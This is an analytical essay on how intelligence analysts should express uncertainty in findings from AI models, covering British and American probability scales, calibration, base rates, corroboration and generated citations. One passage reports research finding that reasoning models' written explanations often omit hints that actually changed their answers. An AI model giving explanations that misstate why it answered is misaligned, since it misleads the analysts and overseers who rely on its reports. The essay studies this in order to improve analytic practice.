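The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) leads Britain's intelligence analysis profession. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) divides the probability scale into seven approximate ranges, called the probability yardstick.

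| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5 percent |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20 percent |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35 percent |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50 percent |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75 percent |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90 percent |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100 percent |

The British yardstick's ranges have gaps between them. A calculated probability of 78 percent falls between "likely" and "highly likely", and no term covers exactly even odds. The gaps do little harm when an analyst chooses a term by judgment, but someone converting a model's figures into words will repeatedly find figures that no term covers. By contrast, ODNI's bands for "likely" and "very likely" meet at 80 percent.

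PHIA prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55 percent can look too precise, and because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. The concern about precision is probably stronger for a machine's cylinder count, since a reader may take a computer's 0.93 as a measurement. The lack of quantitative data is a weaker reason in this case, because the count comes from a calculation.

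British analysts also rate their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low. They consider the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. An analyst could warn there that nobody has tested the detection model on nuclear sites, although PHIA does not specify whether that is a weakness of information or of rigour.

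According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, every member of the profession who does all-source assessment is "subject to" the Common Analytical Standards and will use the yardstick. The standards call for assessments that are independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely (PHIA, 2025). Most of their detailed provisions use "should", as in the American directive, and neither the standards nor the guidance on uncertainty mentions AI.

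Some of the general wording still applies to a machine's finding. Analysts should explain any probabilistic language that does not come from the yardstick, so a model score could appear in a British assessment if the analyst explained what it meant. They should also record their methods and "may" refer to them in the product, so the detection model should appear in the analyst's records, but the analyst need not mention it to the minister. Individual assessment bodies can expand on the standards, so Defence Intelligence, for example, could add rules on AI without waiting for PHIA.

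### Why an analyst cannot copy a model score

A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 90 percent of the findings it scores at 0.9 should prove true, and 60 percent of those it scores at 0.6. Training a system to be accurate doesn't necessarily make it calibrated, so an agency has to test for calibration.

If the agency checks 100 findings that the model scored at 0.9 and discovers that only 70 were true, that record supports only "likely" under either country's rules. An analyst who copied the score would have written "highly likely" under British rules or "very likely" under US rules, leading readers to expect about 10 errors instead of 30.

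The agency can correct for this by treating a score of 0.9 as a probability of 0.7, an adjustment engineers call recalibration. The corrected figure is still rough because it is based on only 100 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 78 percent.

The correction also depends on new photographs resembling the old ones. In a hypothetical test, 500 of 1,000 objects are uranium hexafluoride cylinders and the rest are ordinary gas tanks. The model marks 400 of the cylinders and wrongly marks 50 of the tanks, so 89 percent of its marks are correct. The agency then uses it across an industrial region where only 50 in 1,000 objects are such cylinders. If the model's error rates stay the same, it marks 40 cylinders and 95 tanks per 1,000 objects, so only 30 percent of its marks are correct. A mark that was "highly likely" to be correct in the test is therefore "unlikely"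 to be correct in the region.

Models also get worse with age. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found this in 91 percent of cases, as the data the models were used on diverged from their training data. A correction that an agency worked out two years ago may therefore no longer hold. If a biased model influences what the agency collects next, the new data will share the bias, and the model may then score its own mistakes more highly.

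Even a perfectly calibrated score may not be the probability that the assessment is correct, because the model scores each object separately and the assessment is that three cylinders stood at the dock. If each object has a 70 percent chance of being a cylinder and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Errors in one photograph probably aren't independent, since the same shadow may cause all three, and that would put the chance between 34 and 70 percent. The model may also have missed a fourth cylinder.

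Some scores only rank items and are not probabilities. The model that sorted 4,000 documents on frequency converters may give one a relevance score of 0.9 only to place it above another at 0.8. An analyst can use such scores to decide what to read first, but she cannot recalibrate them to find out whether the engineer was telling the truth.

### The world, the data and the model

A single score can hide several kinds of uncertainty, each with a different remedy. Some uncertainty is about the world. A foreign government may not have decided whether to enrich uranium to weapons grade, in which case no photograph taken today can show what it will decide. Some is about the data, as when haze covers half of a dock or an intercept breaks off mid-sentence. The rest is about the model, which may not have been trained on the type of cylinder in the image.

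Researchers divide uncertainty in other ways. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory staff, uses the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data that nobody can remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which is a limit of the model's knowledge that more information might remove. It also describes "interaction uncertainty", which arises when a person and a machine misunderstand each other's goals. For language models, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty in the input, the reasoning, the model's parameters and the prediction.

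Neither scheme matches an analyst's choices well. Haze in a photograph causes irreducible uncertainty for a model that has only that photograph, but the agency can take another satellite photograph the next day. For finished analysis, it is more useful to ask who could reduce the uncertainty. A collector can get a better picture, and an engineer can test the model on more nuclear sites. If a foreign leader has not yet made a decision, the analyst has to express the uncertainty about it and the policymaker has to accept it.

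This also determines where each kind of uncertainty belongs in the assessment. Doubt about what the foreign government will do affects the likelihood of the plant opening. An untested model or a poor photograph mainly lowers analytic confidence in any judgment that depends on the count, though it also makes the count itself less likely to be correct. The 0.9 describes pixels, so it does not belong in a sentence about what the government intends the plant to do.

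### How well language models state their own confidence

A detection model produces a score as part of its work, but an analyst using a language model has to choose how to get one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three methods across 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first method uses the probabilities that the model computes for each word or word fragment as it writes. The second uses a number the model gives when asked, such as "85 percent", and the third uses the hedges in its prose, such as "probably".

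Word probabilities measure how expected the wording was, so a false sentence in a familiar phrase can score higher than a true sentence about an unusual event. If asked for a number, the model generates "85 percent" in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the figure may reflect how people write.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that the confidence models stated in longer answers was systematically biased and only weakly related to whether the answer was correct. The most reliable signal was how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. If 18 of 20 attempts translate *obogashchenie* as "enrichment", the score is 0.9.

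An analyst could use this method, but would have to run the query 20 times. The method measures how stable the model's answer is, not whether it is correct. If the rest of the file is about a nuclear plant, the model may give the nuclear meaning every time, even when the speaker is talking about copper ore. Disagreement among the 20 answers is a good reason to call a linguist, but agreement is a much weaker reason not to call one.

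The same study warns against judging these methods by expected calibration error alone. To compute this common measure, testers group answers by confidence score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right and assigns each one a confidence score of 70 percent has an error of zero, but its scores don't help an analyst tell which 30 answers are wrong.

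A second imaginary model also gets 70 answers right. It scores 60 answers at 0.95, of which 54 are correct, and 40 answers at 0.55, of which 16 are correct. These scores are too high by 5 and 15 percentage points, so the model's calibration error is 9 points (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15), worse than the first model's. Yet an analyst who checks only the 40 low-scoring answers will find 24 of the 30 mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* therefore treats calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as separate tasks. An analyst needs calibration to choose between "likely" and "highly likely", while an agency choosing what to send for human review needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones.

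*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the words models use match their internal uncertainty, across many models, datasets and prompting methods. The models "largely fail" at this, and language models often state false claims assertively. According to *MetaFaith*, much earlier work aligned confidence with accuracy but ignored how the tone of a sentence affects the reader. The mismatch matters most for drafting assistants, because an assistant's "very likely" may reflect neither the analyst's evidence nor the model's own uncertainty. The analyst should replace it with a term she has chosen from the yardstick or ODNI's scale.

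Long summaries are even harder to score. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review, finds that existing measures fail to capture the meaning of longer passages. If a summary of sixty reports makes ten claims and one is false, it is unclear what score the summary should get. An analyst who needs to rely on one of those claims should look for it in the reports.

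These studies date from April 2025 to February 2026, and later models may do better. None reports an error rate for secret intercepts in Russian, so an agency would have to test each model on its own material, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

### How people react to stated uncertainty

Even accurate scores help only if the reader uses them well. Dreslin and Baweja's review addresses how readers use scores and did not measure how reliably models indicate their own limits. They also designed an interview study with analysts at four national laboratories but had not yet conducted it when they published in July 2025.

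The experiments they review are moderately encouraging. In one, people who had learned in advance that a system was uncertain lost less trust in it when it failed. In another, novices slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. People benefit most when they learn why the system is uncertain, which suggests that telling readers it has not been tested on nuclear sites is more useful than giving only a percentage.

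In one study, a continuous visual display of uncertainty significantly increased trust for 58 percent of participants who had started with a negative attitude to AI, which is an improvement only if the system deserved more trust. Another study found that people relied on AI more, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain, as most of an intelligence analyst's tasks are.

The study closest to finished analysis, by Dhami, Witt and De Werd, compared words with visual displays in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the wording than in the displays, but they were inconsistent in every format. A fixed vocabulary therefore probably helps, but it does not guarantee that two analysts or two ministers will interpret "likely" the same way.

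### What the CETaS study found

Hughes and her colleagues at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, studied how analysts should communicate AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work. The team defined AI-enriched intelligence as intelligence insights derived "in part or in whole" from machine learning or generative AI. An assessment that combines the cylinder count with ten agents' reports would therefore qualify, even though only the count came from a machine.

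The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The team reviewed the literature, consulted a few academic and industry experts, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a simulated crisis over election security. Their briefing included results from a fictitious but plausible classification model.

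The study argues firmly that analysts also take a risk when they avoid AI. An analyst who ignores available tools may miss patterns in the data and so breach PHIA's standard that assessments be comprehensive. But AI adds to the uncertainty analysts already face. An early machine warning of an attack may anchor a reader's view even after human analysis suggests a lower risk, and a chain of models may compound errors in ways that are hard to trace. Checking outputs by hand may use up the time that AI saved. The organisation that writes the assessment remains responsible for evaluating error rates and other technical measures.

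In the exercise, senior officials were warier of AI than of their usual sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They saw its output as a good reason to investigate further, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action. This suggests that a minister would accept "the model found three cylinders" more readily than "the model concludes that the plant is for weapons".

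Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those with expertise led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they did not feel confident enough to decide. A minority asked for details of the model's training, testing and past use.

This is useful evidence of what officials wanted in January 2024, but weaker evidence of what helps them decide well. Sixteen people took part in one exercise, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The officials may also have been more sceptical of an invented system than they would be of one their staff had used for years. The exercise had no correct answer against which to compare ways of presenting the uncertainty. The team left out intelligence from allies, so the study does not cover machine-derived findings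 that reach London from Washington.

### A single rating for the machine

Hughes and colleagues propose a method for reducing technical detail as a finding moves towards the minister. The analyst starts with measures such as error rates, precision and recall, and with information on where the model and its training data came from. She reduces these to two qualities, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, then combines them into a "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps her choose the yardstick term and the wording of the confidence statement.

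The method would give analysts in different organisations a shared routine, and it keeps decimals out of the final paper. But combining the measures loses information. A model that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous might get the same middling rating as one that is consistently mediocre. An analyst should check every important finding from the erratic model, but applying the same correction each time might be enough for the mediocre one.

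An analyst may also count the same weakness twice. If a low rating leads her to write "likely" instead of "highly likely" and also to lower her analytic confidence, the reader may discount the finding more than the evidence justifies. The method does not separate these effects. The name is also unfortunate, because statisticians already use "confidence" in a technical sense and British assessments already carry an analytical confidence rating. A rating for the whole model can't show whether this particular photograph was hazy, so the analyst still needs to look at the finding itself.

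### The six recommendations and what followed

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations, some of them without naming a body to carry them out.

| Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|
| Write guidance on expressing AI-related uncertainty, with standard terms and a threshold for telling readers about AI | PHIA |
| Keep the main text readable for non-technical readers and supply technical detail on request | The assessment community |
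| Find out what training analysts need, then develop it | UK Intelligence Assessment Academy, with the assessment bodies |
| Brief decision-makers and their staff on how AI works and how agencies check it | No body named |
| Offer short expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI | Joint Intelligence Organisation and National Security Secretariat, drawing on government scientific advisers |
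| Accredit AI systems against minimum standards, and accredit each organisation's own checks | No single owner; PHIA to help with principles, technical authorities with testing |

Participants in the study generally agreed that the final intelligence paper would rarely need more than a statement that analysts had used AI. Hughes and colleagues thought even this might be unnecessary where AI played a peripheral part. That approach relies on the analyst having already allowed for the machine's weaknesses.

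The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the report in its foreword. When it was published on 23 April 2024, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised only to "carefully consider the findings", according to the government's news release *Alan Turing Institute*. His party lost office that July. No public reply from his government or its successor to the individual recommendations has been found, though one may exist.

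PHIA could have acted on the first recommendation when it published its guidance on uncertainty and its analytic standards on 24 March 2025, eleven months after the study, but neither document covers AI. Hughes and colleagues mention detailed policies on AI inside the intelligence agencies that the public cannot read, and PHIA may have issued something similar to assessment staff, so the omission does not show that it ignored the advice. A January 2026 version of the Joint Intelligence Organisation's web page refers to projects on "the impact of emerging technologies" but lists no guidance on AI.

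The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* refers civil servants to the government's AI Playbook, which sets out ten principles for safe and effective use. The Playbook is general advice for the whole public sector and does not cover whether a score of 0.9 supports "highly likely" in an assessment.

In a later CETaS paper, *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) examine what limits the supply of and demand for services that check AI systems. Such a market could supply testers for the accreditation programme, but the paper does not cover how to word uncertainty for a minister. Accreditation may not reassure everyone, since research that Dreslin and Baweja cite found that certificates increased novices' trust in AI but could lower that of experts who saw them as superficial marketing.

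### How much technical detail to give decision-makers

Two British inquiries concerning Iraq support giving decision-makers more detail. Lord Butler's review (2004) found that several of the Joint Intelligence Committee's key judgments had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The Chilcot inquiry (2016) concluded that decision-makers must understand how robust the evidence is. A minister who orders military action because of a cylinder count will have to answer for it, and can hardly question the count without knowing how the model performs. More detail also helps protect decision-makers when analysts have misunderstood their own tools.

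Leaving the detail with the analyst has practical advantages. Ministers have little time, and one official told the CETaS team that a report has gone wrong if the reader needs any skill to interpret it. During the pandemic, scientific advisers gave Boris Johnson a great deal of modelling, and Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that he struggled with the terms and statistics. More detail can also distort a decision. Readers may give a carefully described tool more weight than the other sources, and people who know the foreign country well but little about AI may stop contributing when the discussion turns to recall and thresholds.

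Hughes and colleagues' compromise is to present the detail in layers, with plain language in the main text and a technical annex for those who ask. This seems reasonable, but it works best for readers who already know what to ask. The official who knew little about AI would probably not have requested the annex. The main text should therefore include any weakness that could change the decision, whether or not the reader shows interest in the technology.

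Butler's criticism supports this division. He wanted readers to know the limits of the intelligence, which doesn't require them to know every measurement behind those limits. An analyst can leave "precision" and "recall" in the annex without hiding anything important, but if she leaves out the lack of tests on nuclear sites, the minister will overestimate the evidence. She has to understand the measurements well enough to decide what the minister needs to know. If she doesn't, nobody has considered the detail, and the agency should have a technical specialist read the draft.

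For the cylinders, assuming that the agency's correction from 0.9 to 0.7 still holds and that no imagery analyst has yet looked, the main text of a British assessment might read:

> A detection model marked three objects at the loading dock as uranium hexafluoride cylinders. Each is likely to be one, but it is less certain that all three are. Our confidence is low because the model has had few tests on nuclear sites. Our confidence could rise if an imagery analyst examined the photograph.

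The annex could then give the score of 0.9, the 70 correct findings out of 100 and the date of the test. The minister would not need those figures to see that it may be worth waiting for someone to look at the photograph.

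## Corroboration: what must support a machine-derived finding

An imagery analyst who examines the photograph of the loading dock can correct the detection model's mistakes, but she is looking at the same photograph. If the foreign government had put three dummy cylinders on the dock, they would probably fool both her and the model. An intercepted call between suppliers about a delivery of uranium hexafluoride would help more, because putting dummies on the dock would not produce such a call.

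Corroboration is support from evidence that does not depend on the same source, data or model. It is easily confused with validation, which tests whether a system performs well enough for a given use, and with verification, which compares a particular output with the material cited as its basis.

Suppose a model's summary of an agent's report includes the statement that frequency converters reached the plant in March. The agency validated the model on 500 old reports and found 98 percent of its statements accurate. The analyst verifies this statement by opening the report, which quotes an engineer as saying that the converters came in March. But no other report, photograph or customs record indicates a delivery, so the finding passes validation and verification but fails corroboration. If the engineer was lying or repeating a rumour, the first two checks could not reveal it, because both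 compare the model's output with a report and the error would be in the report.

Conversely, a model might invent the delivery, and customs records might happen to show one. The analyst should then cite the customs records and delete the model's sentence.

### What the public texts require

We found no public American or British rule that requires corroboration for an AI-derived finding, although agencies may have one in classified manuals. The table shows how close the American texts come to such a rule.

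| Text | Closest provision | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Ethics Framework | Accuracy testing; a question on how staff "independently verified" results | Validation, perhaps verification |
| 2024 Governance Framework (rescinded) | Realistic testing, outside evaluation and monitoring of high-impact uses | Validation |
| ICD 505 | Traceability (D.7.b); design that lets staff meet the analytic standards (D.7.c) | Mainly verification |
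| ICD 203 | Use of all relevant information, contrary information and alternatives | Corroboration, indirectly |
| ICD 206 | Summary of which sources corroborate or conflict | Corroboration, but only encouraged |
| NSPM-11 | Reliable, robust systems and standard test methods | Validation |

ICD 505 contains no explicit second-source rule. In D.7.b, ODNI requires agencies to maintain data traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". For a tool that summarises sixty reports, an agency can usually do this by linking each sentence of the summary to a report. This is harder for a detection model, because the agency knows which photograph went in but usually cannot tell which of the thousands of training photographs led the model to call a shape a cylinder. ODNI did not define "practicable", so an agency could also argue that a full trace would cost too much.

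A good trace lets the analyst verify a finding, though it cannot provide a second source if she has only one. It can also show her that two findings come from the same photograph, which helps her judge whether they corroborate each other.

D.7.c requires AI to be designed so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. It also requires that the data agencies give to AI, and access to what it produces, follow the "responsibility to provide" principle, under which agencies make their information available to one another. An analyst can therefore look for supporting evidence in another agency's files. But the same access also spreads AI outputs, so what she finds there may be a copy of the finding she started with.

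Other clauses could in principle help an analyst learn that two detectors are versions of one model. Agencies must track the origin of their AI models and list them in a registry that staff across the intelligence agencies can search. ODNI also ordered minimum standards for documenting training data, particularly data that a computer generated or filled in. However, ODNI left its chief AI officer to decide what the registry contains, and nobody has to consult the registry before treating two models as separate sources.

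CIA practice appears unsettled. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that, according to Michael Ellis, analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. The article lists four open questions, about sourcing and validation, confidence, the line between machine synthesis and human judgment, and standards for generated content. None is about independent evidence. In Britain, the clearest public demand for such evidence has come from readers of intelligence. Senior officials in the CETaS exercise wanted other intelligence to support the classification model's results.

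### The testing rules of 2020 and 2024

The US Intelligence Community's 2020 Ethics Framework covers testing at length, but this guidance concerns the model rather than any individual finding. Staff consider which measure suits the task, what level of performance they need, and what harm false positives and false negatives would do. They also consider where to record the results, how far performance may drift from its baseline, and how often to check it.

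The Framework's question "How were the results independently verified?" does not clearly require corroboration, because the Framework does not distinguish corroboration from independent verification. A second analyst who recounts the cylinders in the photograph has verified the count independently of the first analyst, while an agent at the dock who reports three cylinders has corroborated it. The question also follows others about datasets and how staff assessed accuracy, so "results" may mean test results.

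The 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* was more specific about data. Before using high-impact AI, agencies had to document, as far as practicable, where the data came from, how they related to the task, whether they covered the range of real inputs, and whether their source was reliable. An agency that could not see a vendor's data had to obtain a sufficient description of them. These checks, like the realistic testing and monitoring the framework also required, validated the system before or alongside its use and did not apply to each finding.

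The outside evaluators were independent only in that they had not developed the system. They could report that a detector finds 90 percent of weapons sites without knowing anything about the site in a particular assessment. The drafters presumed AI-only finished analysis to be high-impact, so these practices applied to it in addition to the warning for readers. But an agency that had met both requirements could release an AI-only report without corroborating evidence.

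Validation is also weakest for some of the questions that matter most. Many intelligence questions concern events with no close precedent, as Ellison points out, so there may be too few past cases, or too little variety among them, to justify using AI at all. For example, photographs of secret biological weapons plants are rare. If an agency had ten and its detector recognised nine, the measured hit rate would be 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

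### How far the general standards fill the gap

The ordinary duties in ICD 203 support corroboration more than any of the rules on AI do. ODNI tells analysts to identify critical gaps in their information and work with collectors to fill them. An analyst whose only evidence is a machine's flag has such a gap and can request a new photograph or ask whether anyone has an agent nearby.

Analysts must consider alternative explanations, which ODNI calls particularly important when an unlikely event could have grave results. A suspected weapons site is a good example. A building with large fermenters and heavy air filtration might make weapons or vaccines. To decide which, the analyst has to ask what she would see in one case but not the other, such as military guards, unusual purchases or staff who never publish. She can rarely tell from the original photograph, so considering alternatives tends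 to lead her to other evidence.

She should also state any assumption that serves as the "linchpin" of her argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. One such assumption can be that the detector identified the building correctly. If she writes that her judgment depends on this assumption and that nothing else points to weapons work, the reader learns that corroboration is missing.

ICD 206 comes closest to a corroboration rule. In it, ODNI strongly encourages a summary statement that covers, among other things, which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". This guidance is about describing corroboration, not obtaining it, so an analyst could follow it by writing "no other source corroborates the detector".

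ICD 206 also defines a source so broadly that counting sources is unreliable. A source can be a person or any "discrete parcel of data", including a database record. A photograph, a model's report on the photograph and a database entry copied from that report could therefore count as three sources, each with its own endnote. But ODNI says a citation should point to the most original source in a form suitable for analysis. An analyst who follows that advice will probably have one endnote, for the photograph, which shows the reader more accurately how much evidence there is.

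These general duties work only if the analyst realises how little a single flag may prove. This is hard to judge by intuition, as a hypothetical example shows.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose an agency uses a detector to screen 10,000 industrial sites for biological weapons work, and 100 of them (1 percent) do such work. The detector flags 90 percent of the weapons sites (its hit rate) and 5 percent of the harmless sites (its false-alarm rate).

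1. It flags 90 percent of the 100 weapons sites, which is 90.
2. It flags 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless sites, which is 495.
3. It therefore flags 585 sites, and the chance that any one flag is right is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15 percent.

The detector rarely flags any given harmless site, but harmless sites outnumber weapons sites 99 to 1, so most of its flags are false alarms.

The agency now gives the 585 flagged sites to a second detector that is equally accurate and makes errors independently of the first. The second detector flags 90 percent of the 90 weapons sites (81) and 5 percent of the 495 harmless ones (24.75 on average). A site that both detectors flag has about a 77 percent chance (81 ÷ 105.75) of being a weapons site.

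Suppose instead that the second detector repeats the first one's answer half the time and judges for itself the other half. Of the 90 weapons sites, it copies 45 flags and flags 90 percent of the other 45, for a total of 85.5. Of the 495 harmless sites, it copies 247.5 flags and flags 5 percent of the other 247.5, for a total of about 259.9. The chance that a site flagged by both is a weapons site is then 85.5 ÷ 345.4, or about 25 percent.

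| Evidence | Weapons sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Chance that the site is a weapons site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 495 | 15 percent |
| Two independent detectors | 81 | 24.75 | 77 percent |
| Two detectors, one copying half the time | 85.5 | 259.9 | 25 percent |

In ODNI's vocabulary, a weapons site is "very unlikely" after one flag and "likely" after two independent flags. An analyst who did not know about the copying would write "likely" when the evidence supported only "unlikely".

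She would not discover the copying through ordinary validation, which tests each detector separately. Across all 10,000 sites, the copying detector still finds 90 percent of the weapons sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, because the detector it copies has the same rates. To detect the copying, the agency has to test the two together. On 10,000 sites known to be harmless, two independent detectors would both raise a false alarm at about 25 sites, while the partly copying pair would do so at about 260.

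Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the second detector does not flag the site, the chance that it is a weapons site falls to about 2 percent, whether or not that detector sometimes copies the first. A detector that sometimes copies can disagree only when it has not copied, so its disagreement is as strong as evidence from an independent detector. An analyst with two closely related models should therefore give little weight to their agreement but take any disagreement seriously.

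The result depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows for secret weapons sites. Suppose an agent had already named the site, and the agency knew that such tips were right only one time in five. Of 100 sites named this way, the detector would flag 18 of the 20 weapons sites and 4 of the 80 harmless ones, so a flag would be right 82 percent of the time. The agent's tip, though unreliable, would then add slightly more support than a second independent detector, provided the agent and the detector did not tend to pick the same harmless buildings.

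The false-alarm rate also affects how often a flag is right. If it doubled to 10 percent because the region had many breweries, a single flag would be right only about 8 percent of the time. A fall in the hit rate from 90 to 56 percent would have a smaller effect, leaving a flag right about 10 percent of the time.

### How two sources become one

Detectors are independent in the sense used above when their mistakes have unrelated causes. Different names, owners or code do not guarantee this.

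Two agencies may buy detectors from different companies, but the detectors are not fully independent if they were trained on the same labelled photographs. If whoever labelled the photographs mistook a type of brewery tank for a weapons fermenter, both detectors will probably repeat the error. Separate training data would fix that mistake, but would not help much with a vaccine plant that looks like a weapons plant from above. To tell those plants apart, the analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records or an intercepted call.

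Shared imagery causes a similar problem, since any haze or shadow in a photograph affects both models that analyze it. The overlap can be hard to notice when companies resell each other's data. For example, two vendors might each report activity at the site after buying images from the same satellite pass. Pangea Research warns that each transfer between companies can remove context or obscure where the data came from. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to determine the original source of commercial data. Analysts could use that information to discover that two vendors relied on the same satellite.

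A model's summary can also be mistaken for a separate source. For example, an agent reports that a scientist has ordered unusual freeze-dryers. A model summarises the report, and an officer saves the summary in a research database without a citation. Another analyst later finds both the agent's report and the database entry, and cites both. Her paper now appears to have two sources for the order, though both come from the same agent. If the model had changed "freeze-dryers" to "equipment for drying pathogens", the database entry would even seem to add new information.

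Traceability under D.7.b should expose this loop, if the database preserved the link to the agent's report. Callum Andrew, a writer on open-source intelligence whom Babel Street cites, advises analysts to evaluate information as close to its source as possible and to reject second-hand summaries, which would exclude this one. Federal News Network reports that the 2024 open-source standard calls for agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" data, which should leave fewer stray summaries in circulation.

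A hostile government may create false corroboration on purpose. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US agencies wanted new tradecraft and training to counter false information from generative AI. Forty online posts about guards and dead livestock near the site might come from forty residents or from one intelligence officer using a chatbot. Their number is weak evidence unless the analyst has some reason to think different people wrote them.

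Human reviewers can lose their independence too. An imagery analyst who sees a red box labelled "fermenter" before she studies the building may agree with the label, so she should first receive the photograph without the box and write down what she sees. A second language model can be biased in the same way if an analyst asks it to confirm that the site makes weapons, because the question contains the first model's answer. Its agreement would be stronger evidence if the analyst asked a neutral question and supplied the original documents, though both models may have been trained on much of the same text.

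### Generated citations and stated reasoning

McMahon argues that an AI tool needs to cite its source documents so that analysts can find the original material, match it with the output and recreate the finding. He also wants the tool to mark the exact words it took from a document, for instance with quotation marks. Both would make verification much quicker if the citations are right.

Published measurements suggest that the sources AI models cite often do not fully support their answers. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers lacked full support from the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual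 statements had no support. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, and found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent.

Newer models may do considerably better, and a tool that searches a closed library of intelligence reports has an easier task than one that searches the web. These figures give an agency reason to measure its own tool's error rate, but they are not an estimate of that rate. Even a much lower rate would matter in a long paper. If each generated citation had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, a paper with 40 of them would have an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error.

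A correct citation verifies the finding but does not corroborate it. If a tool cites three newspaper articles about the site and all three repeat one government statement, the analyst can confirm every citation and still have only one source.

Some tools also explain how they reached an answer, and an analyst may treat a sensible explanation as further support. McMahon wants tools to meet criteria from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The 2020 Ethics Framework also notes that AI can reach the expected result using inappropriate criteria.

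In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether explanations meet this standard. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

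An intelligence request can easily contain a hint. If an analyst asks about "the suspected weapons site", a model may answer "weapons" because of her wording and then explain the answer by pointing to the fermenters and fences. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are an artificial test, and both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to the tools agencies use today. But an analyst cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it gives the real reason for the answer. She can use it as a list of things to check, such as whether the photograph shows fermenters. She should not count it as a second reason to believe the answer, because the same model produced both.

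### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgment

An agency could require two sources for every AI-derived finding in an assessment. This rule would be easy to teach and check. It would also hold up better under pressure than an instruction to use judgment, because an analyst whose minister is waiting can nearly always persuade herself that a particular finding is good enough.

People can count sources much more easily than they can judge whether the sources are independent. When Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, he cited four human sources. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the main one, codenamed Curveball, had fabricated his account, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about another before the speech. A rule that only counted sources would have accepted the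 claim. It might also have accepted the false report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot had combined public information with classified intercepts.

Scale is another difficulty. According to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, the agency that handles US satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 new data points per second in 2023. At that volume, analysts could not find a second source for every object a model detects. The same article warns that analytic tradecraft can turn into a performative bureaucratic exercise. A two-source rule encourages this, because analysts on a deadline will find a second source to cite even if it does little to support the finding.

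A strict rule would also suppress some true findings. In the invented screening, reporting only the sites that both independent detectors flagged would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 25 but lose nine of the 90 weapons sites that the first detector found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the policymaker would do with the finding. A 15 percent chance that a flagged site is a weapons site justifies ordering another satellite photograph, but 77 percent may be far too low for an air strike. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out every finding that lacks support.

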